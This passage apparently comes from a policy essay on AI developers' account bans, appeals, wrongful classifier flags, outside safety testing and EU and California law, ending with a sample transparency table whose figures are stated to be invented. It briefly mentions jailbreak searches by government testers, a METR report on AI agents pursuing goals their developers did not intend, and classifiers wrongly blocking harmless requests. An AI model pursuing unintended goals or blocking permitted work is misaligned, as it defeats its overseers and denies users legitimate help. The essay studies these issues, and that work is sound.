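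People who lose an account have a clearer way to appeal. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can investigate further, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click "Request a review". The company warns that replies are currently slower than normal. Banned consumer users can still log in to delete their account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI asks people who appeal to explain their account activity and why they think the decision was wrong, and doesn't guarantee that it will restore the account.

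OpenAI commits to more in some descriptions of its process than in others. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is firmer, saying that the company reviews appeals and that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 says a "human agent" reviews appeals against account terminations.

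Some users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter says OpenAI closed their account after they pasted in the CVs of candidates for offensive-security jobs. Their appeal ended with a standard reply that ruled out further appeals, and they had seen the same sentence in replies to other users. A standard reply gives the user no way to tell whether anyone read the case. One sentence about the CVs would have shown that the reviewer had understood the recruiter's explanation.

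Companies can act quickly when they discover a mistake themselves. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of accounts and restored them in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user who got a ban email that day said their appeal was automatically rejected. A support worker suggested appealing again but couldn't say how long it would take. It is unclear from the thread whether this ban was part of the same error.

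Anthropic could probably afford to have a person review every appeal against a ban. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, they would take about 66,000 hours to review, or about 66 full-time reviewers working for six months. Having people review every flag would cost far more, which is a practical reason to reserve human review for account restrictions and repeated mistakes.

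### What the published outcomes show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines them with earlier totals, starting with those that Anthropic (2025) published for late 2024:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
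| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The totals don't show which explanation is right because they combine bans for cyber abuse with bans for other reasons, such as opening an account in an unsupported country.

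They also don't give the rate of wrongful bans. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of all bans in the period, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because spammers and people with many fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But some honest users also give up, so the reversals are likely to understate the number of wrongful bans.

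Anthropic's totals don't cover flagged, refused or rerouted requests, which affect people who never lose an account.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, and links to the company's EU reports. Some of the moderation figures in those EU reports are hard to interpret because of how OpenAI counts. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings under suspension of the service. If that category showed 1,000 actions, a reader would not know how many users lost access and how many only received a warning.

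OpenAI's 2024 report also covers accuracy, but its only figure is a 42% improvement in a moderation model's combined measure of precision and recall, and it doesn't give the starting value.

### What outside tests measure

Anthropic has made voluntary commitments to give US government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside the testers. The commitments also include sharing the safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak so that the government can test them.

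The best-known government results concern harmful requests that safeguards miss. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, Anthropic reported its judgement of how strong they were, but not how often they wrongly flagged harmless requests. The UK AI Security Institute searched for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra covered both missed harmful requests and wrongful flags.

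In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside assessors longer-term access. Anthropic announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

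This is more independence than METR had a few months earlier. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

METR's earlier work suggests that assessors will not focus mainly on wrongful flags. In June, METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that Sol could complete. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside the companies pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Cases such as a wrongly blocked biology student fit poorly into any of this work. Yet assessors inside a company are unusually well placed to check wrongful flags, because they might be able to examine real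 traffic without making it public.

How testers reach a model can also affect what they find. METR used Sol through the API, with access to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but an ordinary ChatGPT user may also encounter age prediction, notes from earlier conversations and checks based on recent activity. On Anthropic's models, fallback is automatic in the apps but optional on the API.

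A tester could measure what consumers experience by sending the same 100 harmless requests from a new ChatGPT account, from an account used for a month of security work, and through the API. A higher block rate on the older account would suggest that its history was causing extra flags. The tester would need to use several accounts of each kind and spread the requests out, because the test itself could trigger account-level checks and distort later results.

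### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to making the Santa Clara requirements law. Article 17 requires companies that store information for their users to give specific reasons when they restrict content, suspend a service or close an account because a user's content is illegal or breaks their terms. Article 20 requires online platforms, which both store users' information and distribute it to the public, to provide a free complaints procedure. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the company can't leave them entirely to automated systems.

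The DSA covers ChatGPT's search function. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Under the designation, described in the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights.

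These additional duties concern the service as a whole and don't give individuals a new right of appeal. But since fundamental rights are among the listed risks, OpenAI would have good reason to assess wrongful restrictions as well as harm it fails to catch.

Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI's duties under the DSA extend to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its messaging, but didn't separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with search. They had already argued in 2023 that ChatGPT should be designated, so they are not neutral on how much the designation covers.

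OpenAI and Anthropic describe the DSA's scope differently. In its report for 2025, OpenAI lists the ChatGPT chat interface as a covered service and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. It lists prompt classifiers among protections that also apply to parts of the service outside the DSA.

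A banned user probably has the strongest claim to be given reasons under Article 17, which mentions closing accounts. The claim is weaker when a private chat falls back to another model, because the developer changes its own answer and leaves the user's text alone. A lawyer could still argue that withholding the model the user chose suspends part of the service.

The designation may help outside researchers sooner than individual users. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. A researcher studying the distress router could plausibly ask how often it reacts to users who show no sign of distress, though OpenAI might object that the router is part of chat, not search.

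### Automated decisions, model rules and state law

As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

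One fallback to an older model almost certainly isn't significant enough for the article to apply. A permanent ban might be, especially for someone who earns a living with the product. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, and found token human involvement insufficient. An AI developer would face a similar argument if its reviewers approved whatever a classifier recommended. A freelance programmer can switch to another AI company more easily than a driver can replace Uber, which may make the effect of a ban less significant.

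The EU AI Act mainly addresses harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A developer whose safeguards repeatedly failed could therefore be in breach, but the article sets no limit on wrongful refusals. Article 53 may help business customers because it requires developers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It is debatable whether a high rate of blocked biology requests counts as a limitation they must disclose.

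California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar emphasis. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't give wrongly flagged users a way to appeal.

Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but that count won't distinguish mistaken referrals from appropriate ones. It is debatable whether the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, because its definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on whether the system can meet a user's social needs.

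### A specimen public report

None of these laws clearly requires developers to publish how often their classifiers wrongly flag requests, but a developer could do so voluntarily each quarter. The sample report below covers one cybersecurity classifier on one model, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Figure for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Requests checked | 1,000,000,000 |
| Requests flagged | 2,000,000 (0.2%) |
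| Sessions with at least one flag | 800,000 of 40,000,000 (2%) |
| Accounts with at least one flag | 300,000 of 10,000,000 (3%) |
| What happened next | 1,700,000 fallbacks; 300,000 refusals |
| Human review of 2,000 random flags | 500 restricted uses; 1,100 in the safety margin; 400 plain errors |
| Estimated restricted requests missed | 100,000 (plausible range 40,000 to 200,000) |
| Flags on the most-flagged 1% of accounts | 60% of all flags |
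| Harmless requests flagged, by language | English 0.14%; Bengali 0.45%; others in an annex |
| User reports of wrongful flags | 12,000 received; 3,000 reviewed by a person; 1,950 upheld |
| Account restrictions | 5,000 imposed; 1,000 appealed; 250 lifted on appeal; 40 lifted without one |
| Time to decide appeals | 7 days promised; median 3 days; 90% on time |
| Changes during the quarter | New classifier on August 12; no government requests |

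The developer could truthfully advertise that it flags only 0.2% of requests. From the full table, a reader could work out that 75% of the flags, or about 1.5 million, fell on requests the policy isn't meant to restrict. That is about 0.15% of harmless requests. The reader could also see that most of these flags came from the safety margin rather than plain errors.

Recall is less certain. If 25% of flags were correct, the classifier caught about 500,000 restricted requests and missed about 100,000, for a recall of 83%. Over the plausible range of misses, recall could be from 71% to 93%. Publishing the range would discourage readers from treating a small change between quarters as progress.

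The breakdown by account shows that the most-flagged 1% of accounts received 1.2 million flags, an average of 12 each, while 97% received none. The developer should also break the results down by product, because a coding agent and a chat app may have very different error rates.

Publishing these totals wouldn't help attackers much, because the totals don't reveal the threshold or the wording that triggers a flag. Attackers might use the dates of classifier changes to decide when to try again, but they can already discover a change by testing.

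The developer's staff, who have a stake in the result, would still decide which flags were correct. An embedded assessor could relabel a random 200 of the 2,000 reviewed flags under the same confidentiality rules. If the staff had marked 50 of those 200 as restricted uses, and the assessor agreed on only 35 and added none, the estimated precision would fall from 25% to 17.5%.
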